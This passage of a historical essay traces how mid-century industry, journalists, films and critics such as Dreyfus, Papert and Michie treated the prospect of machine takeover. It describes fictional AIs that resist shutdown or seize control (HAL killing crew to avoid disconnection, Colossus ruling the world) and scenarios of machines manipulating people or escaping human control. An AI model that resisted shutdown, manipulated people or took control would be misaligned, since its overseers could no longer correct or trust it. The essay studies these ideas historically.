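Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* reports on the historian Charles Yood, who found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a manager shouts at an employee that the firm doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. Yood describes a full-scale publicity campaign by the business-machine industry, which included testimony to Congress. The campaign dealt mainly with jobs, where the industry had some evidence on its side. A 1961 government study of 20 companies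 found that they had laid off only nine of the 2,800 employees whose work was affected by a large new computer. Yood thinks the figure makes the companies look better than they were, since some moved staff to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

The industry was also partly responding to its own claims about the power of computers. Wallace Eckert of IBM had boasted that the company's 1948 calculator could work out a century of the moon's positions, at six-hour intervals, in under two years, a task that would take nearly 55 years by hand. IBM wanted customers to think its machines were powerful enough to buy but not intelligent enough to worry about.

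### Did frightened customers end IBM's research on AI?

A popular story holds that IBM gave up AI because it scared the people who bought computers. In the version Rozek (2014) tells in a trade-press column, *Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O*, the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 announced that machines would do any human work within 20 years. Customers then stopped ordering the IBM 701, and the company suspended its AI research and sent out salesmen to say that "computers can only do what we program them to do". Rozek gives no sources, and parts of the story cannot be right. Simon made the forecast about human work in 1965. IBM had brought out the 704 to succeed the 701 before the workshop met, which is reason enough for customers to stop ordering the older machine.

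Pamela McCorduck gives a better account in *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history that drew on interviews with the people involved. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, quotes her at length. In the late 1950s Rochester managed several AI projects at IBM, including Samuel's checkers program, Alex Bernstein's chess program and Herbert Gelernter's program for proving theorems in school geometry. IBM justified the chess project as a way to show businessmen that computers could handle problems as hard as theirs. But stockholders challenged IBM's president, T. J. Watson, about wasting money on games, and sales executives worried that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy. IBM then ran a hard-sell campaign that presented the computer as a "quick moron", and the Lovelace objection became a kind of slogan.

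In McCorduck's account, the stockholders complained that the research was frivolous, and only the salesmen worried about fear of computers. That fear was also narrow. Ensmenger found that most resistance to computers in companies came from managers, who saw the machines changing their own work and who decided whether to buy them. A manager's worry that a computer may take over his job is different from Turing's worry, though the same slogan can be used to answer both.

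*Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, provides the best evidence of IBM's retreat from AI. IBM had backed the field early, and McCarthy went to work there after Dartmouth because it "looked like a good bet" for serious AI research. But an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, although work on checkers and chess continued. The book does not give the report's reasons, and it relies mostly on published histories and interviews.

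It is also unclear how the projects ended. According to NCCU, Samuel left for IBM's competitors in Europe after the company suspended the work, but in October 1964 Burck described him as a consultant to IBM's director of research. IBM certainly ran a campaign of reassurance, and it very probably lost enthusiasm for AI around 1960. The claim that customers' fear was the cause rests on recollections from years later, and the expense of the research would explain the change just as well.

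Samuel believed the slogan without IBM having to persuade him. He was still defending his reply to Wiener in 1981, long after he retired from the company.

### What *Fortune* told businessmen in 1964

Burck wrote for *Fortune*, a magazine whose readers bought computers. He had read the research and talked to people who disagreed, so his article is good evidence of what a well-informed outsider thought at the time. He listed three fears: that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would become clever enough to push most people into a humiliating position, and that people would hand over important decisions to them. He did not list machines taking control against human wishes, although he opened with Frankenstein's monster and the "bombastic pages of today's science-fiction magazines".

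Burck took his answer to the second fear largely from Samuel, who put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about the same as the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. Burck also reported that, at 5 cents for each nerve cell and 1 cent for each connection, a copy would cost more than $1 quintillion (a billion billion dollars). His own figures do not support this. He gave the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, so the cells would cost $500 million and the connections $10 billion. His total is about a hundred million times too high. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the largest number he mentions, the total would be about $1 trillion. Samuel's other objection, that nobody knew how the brain's cells were connected, was much stronger.

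The article also shows how a forecast of machine dominance could be presented as good news. Burck introduced Minsky as one of the most assiduous optimists and quoted his belief that an era was beginning that would "quite possibly be dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines". Minsky's forecast sounds very like Turing's, but Burck treated it as a claim about how fast the research would go and did not ask who would control the machines.

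Burck took the third fear more seriously. David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had recently warned in *Science* that people would treat a computer's neat answers as solutions to problems it had only partly represented. They also worried that military systems would react too fast for the people supposed to make the decisions. Burck called their case one-sided, since it came "not from experience, but from supposition and extrapolation", but he thought only fools would ignore it. He was confident because he thought the warnings themselves showed that people were unlikely to overlook the danger, and that a company that left its judgment to a machine would lose out to smarter competitors.

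The first reason fails if enough people accept it, because a warning protects nobody when everyone assumes that somebody else has heeded it. The second holds while the machine's judgment is worse than a manager's. Once the machine's judgment is better, or merely faster and good enough, competition will favour the company that hands over more decisions. Burck's complaint about experience was fair, but nobody could have had experience of machines that did not yet exist, so the same complaint could have been made about any early warning.

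In a footnote, Burck reported that many researchers shuddered at the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it aroused "irrelevant emotional responses", for example in people who thought it sacrilegious to imitate the brain. Researchers who disliked their own field's name for this reason were unlikely to volunteer to discuss machines taking over.

### HAL, Colossus and Skynet

Film-makers did depict machine takeover. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL runs a spaceship on a secret mission. HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to be sound, and two astronauts privately agree to disconnect the computer if it proves unreliable. HAL reads their lips and kills all but one of the crew. It tells the survivor that the mission is too important to let him put it at risk.

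Stanley Kubrick, who directed the film, took advice from both Minsky and Good, and HAL's reasoning is close to what worried them. HAL can't reach the goal people gave it if it is disconnected, so it sets out to kill the people who might disconnect it. In the novel Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film, the trouble starts when HAL's makers order it to hide the mission's purpose from a crew it is supposed to inform truthfully. But HAL also has a soft human voice and says it is afraid as the surviving astronaut removes its memory. Audiences could easily see HAL as a murderer with feelings, the kind of machine McCarthy had good reasons to think nobody would build.

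*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) comes even closer to Wiener's example of the war machine. The American government gives a computer, Colossus, control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it. Colossus finds that the Soviet Union has a similar machine and demands a link between them. When the two governments cut the link, it launches a missile. It then rules the world in order to prevent war, which is roughly what its makers asked it to do, and predicts that its designer will come to love it. The program has no errors, but its makers left out that they wanted to go on governing themselves, and they had deliberately made it impossible to correct the omission.

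*The Terminator* (1984) describes how the machines turned on people in less than a minute. A soldier from the future says that a defence network called Skynet "got smart", saw all people as a threat and decided to exterminate them. The rest of the film follows a gun-carrying robot with human skin over a metal skeleton. Minsky published his warning about careless design in powerful programs the same year. Far more people saw the film than read the warning, and the robot is much easier to dismiss because the film doesn't explain why a computer would hate people.

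### "Science fiction" as a reply

After the films, anyone who raised the subject could expect to hear it called science fiction, though the label was older. Good remarked in 1965 that people seldom made his point outside the genre. In 1972 McCarthy called the idea of people and robots as equal partners a "science fiction vision" and explained why he thought it unlikely. Husbands, Holland and Wheeler gave much less explanation in 2008 when they used the phrase "wild ravings".

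Rozek reports that in 2014 the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan dismissed machines that turn on their makers as pixie dust and science fiction, because he saw no sign that computers would ever be conscious. Yet Kaplan also expected computers to learn to manipulate people without any conscious intention. They would study faces and habits and find, for example, that nagging makes somebody exercise. Such unintended manipulation is most of what McCarthy feared from his machine with the reward button. Because films had linked takeover to consciousness, Kaplan could reject takeover by doubting that machines would become conscious, and never compare it with his own forecast.

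An idea's appearance in a film is not evidence for or against it. Novelists described moon landings long before anyone made one. But films do give people a reason to distrust their own reactions, because stories need villains and vivid scenes make events seem more probable than they are. People who think of *The Terminator* when they hear of machine takeover are right to wonder whether the film has influenced them. They then have to examine the argument itself, and the label "science fiction" made it easy to skip that step.

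### Testing the effect

The pioneers had their reasons for discounting machine takeover before they saw the films, so the fear was not simply discredited by bad publicity. Hartree gave the standard answer in 1946, before IBM had a campaign. Samuel published his refutation eight years before HAL reached the cinema, and McCarthy stated his view twelve years before *The Terminator*. The films may help explain why later researchers did not reopen the question.

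It is also unclear whether newspapers were full of the fear. In "Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence" (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz had people label passages that mentioned AI in thirty years of the *New York Times*, starting in 1986. The coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, and worry about losing control of AI grew only towards the end of the period. This does not fit well with the idea that the press kept raising false alarms. However, the study covers only one newspaper and begins after the "giant brain" headlines and all three films, so it cannot show what effect those had.

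In "Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality" (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. The fear of an uprising is paired with the hope for dominance, since people who want powerful machines to defend them have reason to worry that the machines will turn on them. *Colossus* has this plot. The scheme shows that takeover was one theme among several, but it does not measure what readers came to believe.

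Using computers at work may have done more than any publicity to make the fear look silly. By the late 1960s the common complaint about computers was that they did too little. Ensmenger cites a 1968 survey in which only half of corporate users were convinced that their computers had paid for themselves. A year later *Fortune* reported that businessmen who had bought or leased some 60,000 machines were less and less sure they had been worth it. People who struggled with a payroll program every month could see without IBM's reassurance that it was no threat to civilisation. Their experience was sound evidence only about payroll programs, but most people had no other kind of computer to judge by.

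Fiction also helped preserve the warning. Turing referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, and Wiener used the story of the monkey's paw. Minsky traced his interest in how minds work to an Asimov story and put his fullest warning in the epilogue to a novel. McCarthy stated his rule about operational powers while commenting on Minsky's discussion of HAL.

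## Dreyfus and the claim that human-level AI was unreachable

Turing, Good, Simon and McCarthy all expected machines to match human intelligence eventually, but disagreed about what would follow. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, thought digital computers would never get that far. If he was right, nobody needed to settle whether a machine far cleverer than people would want to rule them, because nobody could build one with any known kind of computer.

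Dreyfus argued from phenomenology, a school of philosophy founded by Edmund Husserl that tries to describe experience as people live it, before any theory about its causes. Husserl's successors Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty held that people mostly cope with the world through practical and bodily skill, and only sometimes by reasoning about it.

### Stagnation in four fields

Dreyfus gave a talk in August 1964 at RAND, where Newell and Shaw had developed their programs, and RAND issued the written version the next year. In it Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, described a recurring pattern of early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulty. He found it in the four main fields of research:

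- **Games.** In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a weak player at a simplified form of chess. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In October 1960 the program that he, Newell and Shaw had written lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.
- **Problem solving.** A 1957 program by the same three men proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. Five years later Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs remained unsolved to some extent.
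- **Translation.** Anthony Oettinger built the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, and five government agencies then spent about $16 million on machine translation. By 1963 Oettinger thought the outlook "grim" for anyone who still hoped for good, fully automatic translation.
- **Pattern recognition.** Some programs could learn to read hand-printed letters, but in nearly all of them a programmer had to choose which features of the letters to look for.

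Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what seemed to be dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. He also said that by the researchers' definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

Dreyfus's evidence showed that researchers had promised too much. But about ten years of work on very weak computers could not show whether the obstacles were impossible to overcome or only difficult, so he also needed to explain why programs would not get past them.

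### The abilities he thought no program had

Dreyfus took his chess example from a player whom Newell and Simon had asked to think aloud. The player noticed that one of his opponent's rooks was undefended, then worked through moves that might win it. Dreyfus called this second step "counting out" and agreed that computers can do it. But he did not believe that the player had found the rook by checking every piece, since Newell and his colleagues estimated that a person considers fewer than a hundred positions before a move. He thought the rest of the board stayed at the edge of the player's attention, as faces in a crowd do when someone looks for a friend, and made one area seem worth a closer look. He called this "fringe consciousness" and argued that a digital computer has nothing like it, because a fact affects the computer only if the program explicitly processes that fact.

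People can also separate what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon gave one of their programs a planning method that first solved a simplified version of a logic problem, leaving out minor changes. For this, they themselves sorted the logic system's twelve rules into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones. Dreyfus argued that the sorting was the part that took insight, and that the programmers had done it before the program started.

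The third ability is to tolerate ambiguity. Dreyfus borrowed his example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading researcher on machine translation who had lost faith in its more ambitious aims. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know that the pen is a playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought that no program could work this out. He called the idea of giving the machine a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", since the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Dreyfus added that people remove only as much ambiguity from a sentence as they need to for what they are doing, whereas a computer needs all of it removed.

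Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas. He thought programs could handle two of them, rote association and simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses. They would make only limited progress with complex formal tasks such as chess and advanced mathematics, and none with everyday activities such as using a language or solving riddles. He thought the boundary of what programs could do "is near".

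Even if Dreyfus was right about how people play chess, a computer might get the same results by another method, just as a pocket calculator adds differently from a person. Dreyfus admitted that nobody could set a limit on how closely clever shortcuts might approximate human performance, and shifted his argument to the information a machine would need. Someone betting on a horse may need to know that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Dreyfus argued that a machine would never finish checking every possibly relevant fact, but would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person if it ignored some of them.

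### The four assumptions, know-how and the body

In a book that developed the report into a general critique, Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, attacked four assumptions that he thought kept researchers optimistic:

1. The biological assumption is that the brain works by on-off operations like those of a computer's switches.
2. The psychological assumption is that the mind, whatever the brain is like, works by applying rules to pieces of information.
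3. The epistemological assumption is that even if people do not follow rules, somebody can state rules that would reproduce what they do.
4. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate, definite facts that a program could store.

The biological assumption was easy to attack, because physiologists had found that nerve cells add up signals of varying strength. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes the historian Daniel Crevier's observation that few people still held it in the early 1970s. Dreyfus had argued against the psychological assumption in 1965 by pointing out that a chemical solution settles into equilibrium without calculating anything, although a computer could calculate the result from equations. People might likewise think without following the rules used to describe their thinking.

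Engineers could accept all this and carry on, since they did not need their machines to think as people do. But they did need something like the epistemological and ontological assumptions, because symbolic AI depended on writing down what people know. Dreyfus objected that much human knowledge is know-how, which people cannot fully turn into statements. Dreyfus (1998) later illustrated this with driving, in a University of Houston lecture on the stages by which people acquire a skill. A learner who has moved beyond fixed rules changes up a gear when the engine sounds strained. She can put this into words, but they help only someone who can already recognise the sound.

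Dreyfus thought that people get this background from having bodies. He observed that when someone reaches for water and drinks milk by mistake, the first sip tastes like neither, because the drinker's expectations help determine the taste. He thought speech worked in a similar way, since people hear identical sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect. The machines of the time could distinguish 20 to 100 sound patterns, and he thought they were unlikely to progress much further towards a mechanical secretary that could take dictation from anyone.

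Dreyfus argued that a ranked list of goals was a poor substitute for human needs. A programmer has to specify the list in advance, whereas people's concerns shape what they notice from moment to moment and become precise only when the situation requires it. He therefore thought a machine with such a list would cope badly with ordinary life. Wiener had started from much the same gap between what people want and what they can tell a machine, but concluded that a capable machine would be dangerous. The two conclusions are compatible, because a machine may be good enough at its task to do harm and still miss everything that nobody put on its list.

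Dreyfus wrote that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like the human one, with sense organs and a body, would no doubt be intelligent. But he thought building one was not feasible with the science of the day.

### Papert's reply and the game against MacHack

In 1967 Seymour Papert, who later co-wrote *Perceptrons* with Minsky, arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, which the New York Review of Books calls MacHack. The program won. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game beside Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

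His protest is fair about that sentence, but he had also written that the boundary was near. Papert's (1968) draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, used the program to pose a dilemma. If the program was a significant advance, then Dreyfus's evidence for where the boundary lay was unreliable. If it was not, because it was not a world champion, then the boundary left room for machines that play better than most people, and trying to build them was not a delusion.

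One win over a philosopher does not establish much, and Papert's other points are stronger. Dreyfus had classed checkers as a simple game partly because a program could explore "all possibilities" as far as twenty moves ahead. Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at about seven, so a program looking twenty moves ahead would have to examine 7²⁰ sequences, or about 80,000 trillion. At a million a second, this would take a computer some 2,500 years. Samuel's program played well without looking nearly that far, so checkers differed from chess only in degree.

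Dreyfus had also drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s, without asking what a computer a million times larger might do. He assumed that a program has to search a long list item by item, although people look up telephone numbers without reading the whole directory. Papert replied to the example of the racehorse with the allergy that people have this weakness too, since anyone who is not superhumanly well informed will sometimes do worse than somebody else. The example shows only that machines will not be infallible.

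In a 1967 article, Dreyfus doubted that a robot could calculate its movements fast enough to play table tennis, noting that MIT's robot took minutes to pick up a block. Papert explained that the experimenters had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made programs easier to change. They had cut the time by a factor of ten before the article came out, and the robot had already caught a ball thrown to it.

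Papert distinguished absolute barriers, which no finite machine can cross, from those caused by a lack of theory, money or skilled people. He thought Dreyfus had mistaken a shortage of money and programmers for an absolute barrier. A robot that could see would need to know about shadows, perspective and what makes objects fall over. This knowledge would extend "not to infinity" but perhaps beyond what one programmer could supply.

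Papert was right about the engineering, and he showed that Dreyfus had relied too much on old papers. But in expecting a larger effort to succeed, he assumed that enough programmers working on the problem could state the necessary knowledge, which Dreyfus denied. Papert repeatedly calls Dreyfus incompetent in the memo, which probably made this assumption harder for readers to notice.

### Impossibility from Gödel, and Searle's Chinese room

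The philosopher John Lucas made a more abstract argument in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), based on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a machine could list, one can construct a true sentence, G, that cannot be proved from those axioms. Lucas argued that any machine amounts to such a set of axioms, so there is a G that it cannot prove. Because a person can see that this G is true, he concluded, no machine is an adequate model of the human mind.

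The argument doesn't justify its claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the axioms are consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To know that G itself is true, a person would have to know that the axioms are consistent, which would be hard to know about a system complicated enough to match a human mind. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and suggested that human insight depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

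Even a sound version of the Gödelian argument would do little to rule out machine takeover. It would show that for each machine there is a truth that the machine cannot prove and a person can recognise, but a machine can design weapons or win an argument without proving that truth.

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle argued that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. He imagined himself in a room, using an English rule book to manipulate Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Many philosophers reply that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man in the room does not.

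Even if Searle is right, his argument grants that the program's answers are perfect, so it sets no limit on what a machine can do. If the messages were radar reports and the replies were orders to launch missiles, the missiles would do the same damage whether or not anyone in the room understood the messages.

### Dreyfus on the warnings

Dreyfus mentioned the fear of uncontrollable machines in the introduction to his 1972 book. He discussed HAL and quoted an editorial in which Minsky wrote that machines might learn to improve their own ability to solve problems. Minsky thought this could produce "a spiral of acceleration" and that it might be hard to perfect a reliable "governor" to restrain it. Dreyfus remarked that fourteen years after Simon's predictions, people were warning that robots might soon be difficult to control, and that it was "high time" to compare those predictions with reality.

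He treated the warning as a further example of exaggeration about AI, and moved straight on to the evidence that programs could not yet do simple things. He did not claim there that an intelligent machine would be safe. Readers did not have to work out for themselves that his critique made the warning premature, though he left the argument behind it implicit:

1. Machines could escape human control only if they were at least about as intelligent as people.
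2. Digital computers cannot become that intelligent.
3. So people need not worry about losing control of digital computers.

Wiener would have rejected the first step, because his war machine needed only to be fast, good at its game and trusted by a government. The argument works better against Good and Minsky, whose machines had to be good at improving themselves.

The second step depends on how people program the computer. In 1965 Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical device that processes information, including the brain. He dismissed this as useless in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. He also cited Shannon's suggestion that the answer might be a new type of computer that worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities. Dreyfus therefore predicted a long delay, which would end if somebody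 found a practical way to make a machine work like that.

### What he said about neural networks

Artificial neural networks, which came back into favour in the late 1980s, come close to Shannon's description, although they usually run on ordinary digital computers. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart welcomed them in "Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain" (1988). A network learns a skill from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. The brothers had long said that people learn in much the same way.

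But the Dreyfus brothers doubted that networks would generalise from examples as people do. In 1992 they illustrated the problem with a story about an army that trained a network to spot tanks among trees. It did well until somebody tried it on new photographs. The training pictures with tanks had all been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The story is probably a legend, since nobody has traced the experiment, but researchers have since documented many real cases like it. The brothers suggested that a network might need a human-like body and human needs to notice the same similarities that people do.

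Dreyfus thought neural networks would be disappointing because they could learn something other than what their trainers meant to teach, such as detecting shadows instead of tanks. This problem also bears on control, because in a more capable system the same mistake could affect what it tries to achieve.

### The claim against results up to 2026

Simon's chess prediction came true thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining some 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus had been right to doubt Simon's date, but he was wrong about the limit on what programs could do. Deep Blue's method did not contradict his account of how people play. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, came closer to contradicting his claim about programs. It learned by playing against itself, then beat one of the strongest conventional programs while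 examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with its opponent's 70 million. Its network picked out the moves worth examining, much as Dreyfus said a human player does, though a person still needs to examine far fewer positions.

Machines can now do most of the language tasks he thought they could not. Phones take dictation from almost anyone, and current language models readily infer that the toy box is in a playpen. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had argued more persuasively than debate champions and had been nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In a later article, *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language*, Dreyfus did concede, though, that conversation with a computer like HAL was possible in principle, and doubted only that the techniques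 of the day would achieve it.

Dreyfus expected only limited progress in areas such as advanced mathematics. In July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems on which the best system scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. This refutes the idea that machines cannot get far beyond elementary mathematics, but it does not refute Lucas, who set no limit on how many theorems a machine could prove.

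Chess and mathematics have precise rules, and Dreyfus's real subject was arguably the unfamiliar situation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what matters and what the aim is. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the set in March 2026, the best AI scored about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with extra software, designed by OpenAI, that helps the model manage what it remembers. The puzzles are still much more orderly than everyday situations, and the foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. But they require the player to tell the essential from the accidental in a new setting, which was one of the abilities Dreyfus thought only people had.

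Dreyfus was right about the method that most of the field was using. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project began writing down common sense by hand in 1984, and decades of work and millions of entries did not bring it near human-level AI. Language models learned the relative sizes of pens and toy boxes from enormous quantities of text, without anyone stating them as rules. Defenders of symbolic AI can correctly answer that a digital computer still runs every network by exact rules, but those rules are for multiplying and adding numbers and contain no facts about pens.

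His argument about the body is harder to judge. Language models became fluent without bodies, which counts against the claim that intelligence requires one. A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, and so rely on experience they do not have themselves. Machines that act in the physical world have advanced more slowly. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that a robot arm had won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. Dreyfus was wrong that the calculations would take too long, though the robot came more than fifty years after he and Papert argued about it.

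Reliability also remains in dispute. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both sets of results. Two cases are too few to support a general conclusion, and the models keep improving. Dreyfus would have recognised this mix of excellent technique and poor judgment about what matters. He would have blamed the lack of a human life, but it might equally be a gap that more training will close.

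## The advice to wait, and how many researchers took takeover seriously

Dreyfus thought that no computer then known could be made clever enough to take control. AI researchers who rejected his argument gave other reasons for leaving the danger alone, including that it was too early to deal with it. In June 1972 ten men spent five days at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, discussing what intelligent machines might do to society. They listed many dangers but concluded that the technology needed more time to develop.

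### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Michie, who organised the meeting, had been a wartime code-breaker and a close friend of Good, and now directed research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh University. In August 1970 he began corresponding with the Rockefeller Foundation, the American charity that ran the villa. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs what happened from the foundation's archives and Michie's papers.

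McCarthy and Cordell Green came from Stanford, Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow from Xerox, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. Peter Landin of Queen Mary College, London, and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University were academic computer scientists. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, attended as a "lay assessor". William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie's wife Jean, a psychologist, also attended, but Olson counted her among the wives and Green left her out of his outline.

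The reading Michie chose included Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine. Some of the dangers in Green's outline come from people misusing machines, which might be "aids for political megalomaniacs" or give governments better ways to watch, persuade and coerce their citizens. Even without bad intentions, people might lose freedom as they handed decisions to machines, or lose control of systems too complex for them to understand. The group also feared cut-throat competition between countries.

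Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, explained how people might lose control. Separate computer networks would run a city's telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police and banks, and engineers would gradually join them together by ordinary methods. Later the combined system would also plan and make decisions, using techniques developed for space and undersea robots. The inhabitants would then depend on a system that nobody could fully understand or control.

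No machine in this story acquires a will or a wish for power, so Samuel's reply to Wiener and McCarthy's point about human motives do not answer it. The story is closer to the gradual dependence that Butler described, and its inhabitants might agree to every step without ever agreeing to the result.

The group's remedies were mostly technical. It suggested auditing programs, teaching people how to use intelligent systems, and researching programs that could understand other programs. Bobrow also wanted governments to control large collections of data, to keep them from the megalomaniacs. But Powell found that the participants largely refused to consider limiting their own research. In the conclusion they all signed, they acknowledged that computing already had increasingly important social consequences, but said machine intelligence needed more time before it had "developed to any significant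 degree".

Michie treated the meeting as the start of a study that would last for years. He asked for £4,000 to spend two years on it, although the banker Balfour had warned him that the others showed little support for the idea. He tried to hold another meeting on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find enough money or participants. By then he was discussing the subject mainly with Balfour and inviting outsiders such as a historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams.

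### McCarthy's reasons for waiting

In his April 1972 letter to Michie, McCarthy argued that machines were unlikely to want power and, in his ninth point, that policy on using human-level AI could wait. He thought such AI might take five hundred years or only five, because researchers had probably not yet identified the fundamental problems. When people understood AI well enough to produce it, he argued, they would know much more about the consequences of different policies. They would also have an intelligent system, and one of the first things to ask it about would be those consequences.

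He did not want the research to wait. He considered the suggestion that scientists might do without AI, as mountaineers choose not to land on the summit by helicopter, and replied that humanity had too many urgent technological problems to give up any method that might help. In his eleventh and last point he doubted that the conference would be useful and warned Michie that they "may just waste each other's time", though he did attend.

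McCarthy was right that early rules can be useless. If the group had recommended that every programmer keep a written list of the goals in his program, the rule would have been easy to follow for the General Problem Solver, whose printout already showed its goals. It would mean little for a trained network, whose goals nobody writes down. People who had studied only symbolic programs could hardly have written good rules for other kinds of systems.

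But by McCarthy's own estimates, the discoveries might come within five years, and a machine equal to a person would overtake people on the next generation of computers. People might then have little time between learning what policy they needed and having to apply it. Governments do not usually move that fast. They took twenty-three years after Hiroshima to agree on a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. His second reason, that people could ask the machine, has the same weakness as Good's 1965 proposal, because the machine would already have to be truthful.

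McCarthy's argument also fails to distinguish two kinds of preparation. Detailed rules may have to wait for the technology, but people can study how a machine might mislead its users before anyone has built a capable one. He had done some of that work two sentences earlier, when he described the machine that controls the man with the reward button.

### Whether "too early" was an excuse

Powell argues that the participants' claim that 1972 was too early to speculate was "disingenuous", and that threats to their funding and their own political views of the future motivated it. The first of her two main pieces of evidence is that they did speculate, at length. Michie gave them a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last, asking when machines would match adult human intelligence and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over".

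Her second piece of evidence is a change in the programme. In April 1971 Michie planned to discuss only threats, such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own minds, under the title "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". By the time of the meeting the title referred to "social implications", and Green's outline balanced the risks with benefits such as better education and aids for artists. Meanwhile the mathematician James Lighthill was preparing a review for the British government that would turn funding away from Michie's research. Michie knew about the review, so he had good reason to mention benefits in defence of his budget.

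Funding is a weaker explanation for the decision to wait. Michie had the most to lose from Lighthill's review, yet he was the one who kept trying to continue the study. McCarthy, whose California laboratory did not depend on British grants, was much more doubtful. Balfour, who had no research to protect, was also unsure that "the time is yet right". Powell partly allows for this, attributing McCarthy's attitude mainly to his optimism about AI and saying only that Lighthill's review might have influenced Michie's priorities.

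"Disingenuous" is also a strong word to base on a phrase that McCarthy may never have used. "Too early to speculate" comes from a 2016 book by Margaret Boden, a historian and philosopher of AI, who wrote that he had refused to attend, a mistake that Powell herself corrects. McCarthy's letter is full of speculation, and what he wanted to postpone was policy. It is not dishonest to forecast a problem and think it too soon to make rules about it.

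Powell's more damaging observation is that McCarthy was sure of the benefits. If nobody yet knew enough to plan for the dangers, it is hard to see how McCarthy knew enough to promise adequate safeguards and better-informed policies.

### The poll of sixty-seven computer scientists

Michie's article, published in *Nature* on 23 February 1973, contains the best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought about takeover. Michie reported a 1972 poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

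Respondents also estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a short analysis by a research group that studies AI forecasts, estimates from Michie's graph that answers were split roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. Hardly anyone expected it in less than twenty years. Most respondents thought success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life, so some of those who saw a substantial risk of takeover must also have expected this benefit, unless they skipped one of the questions.

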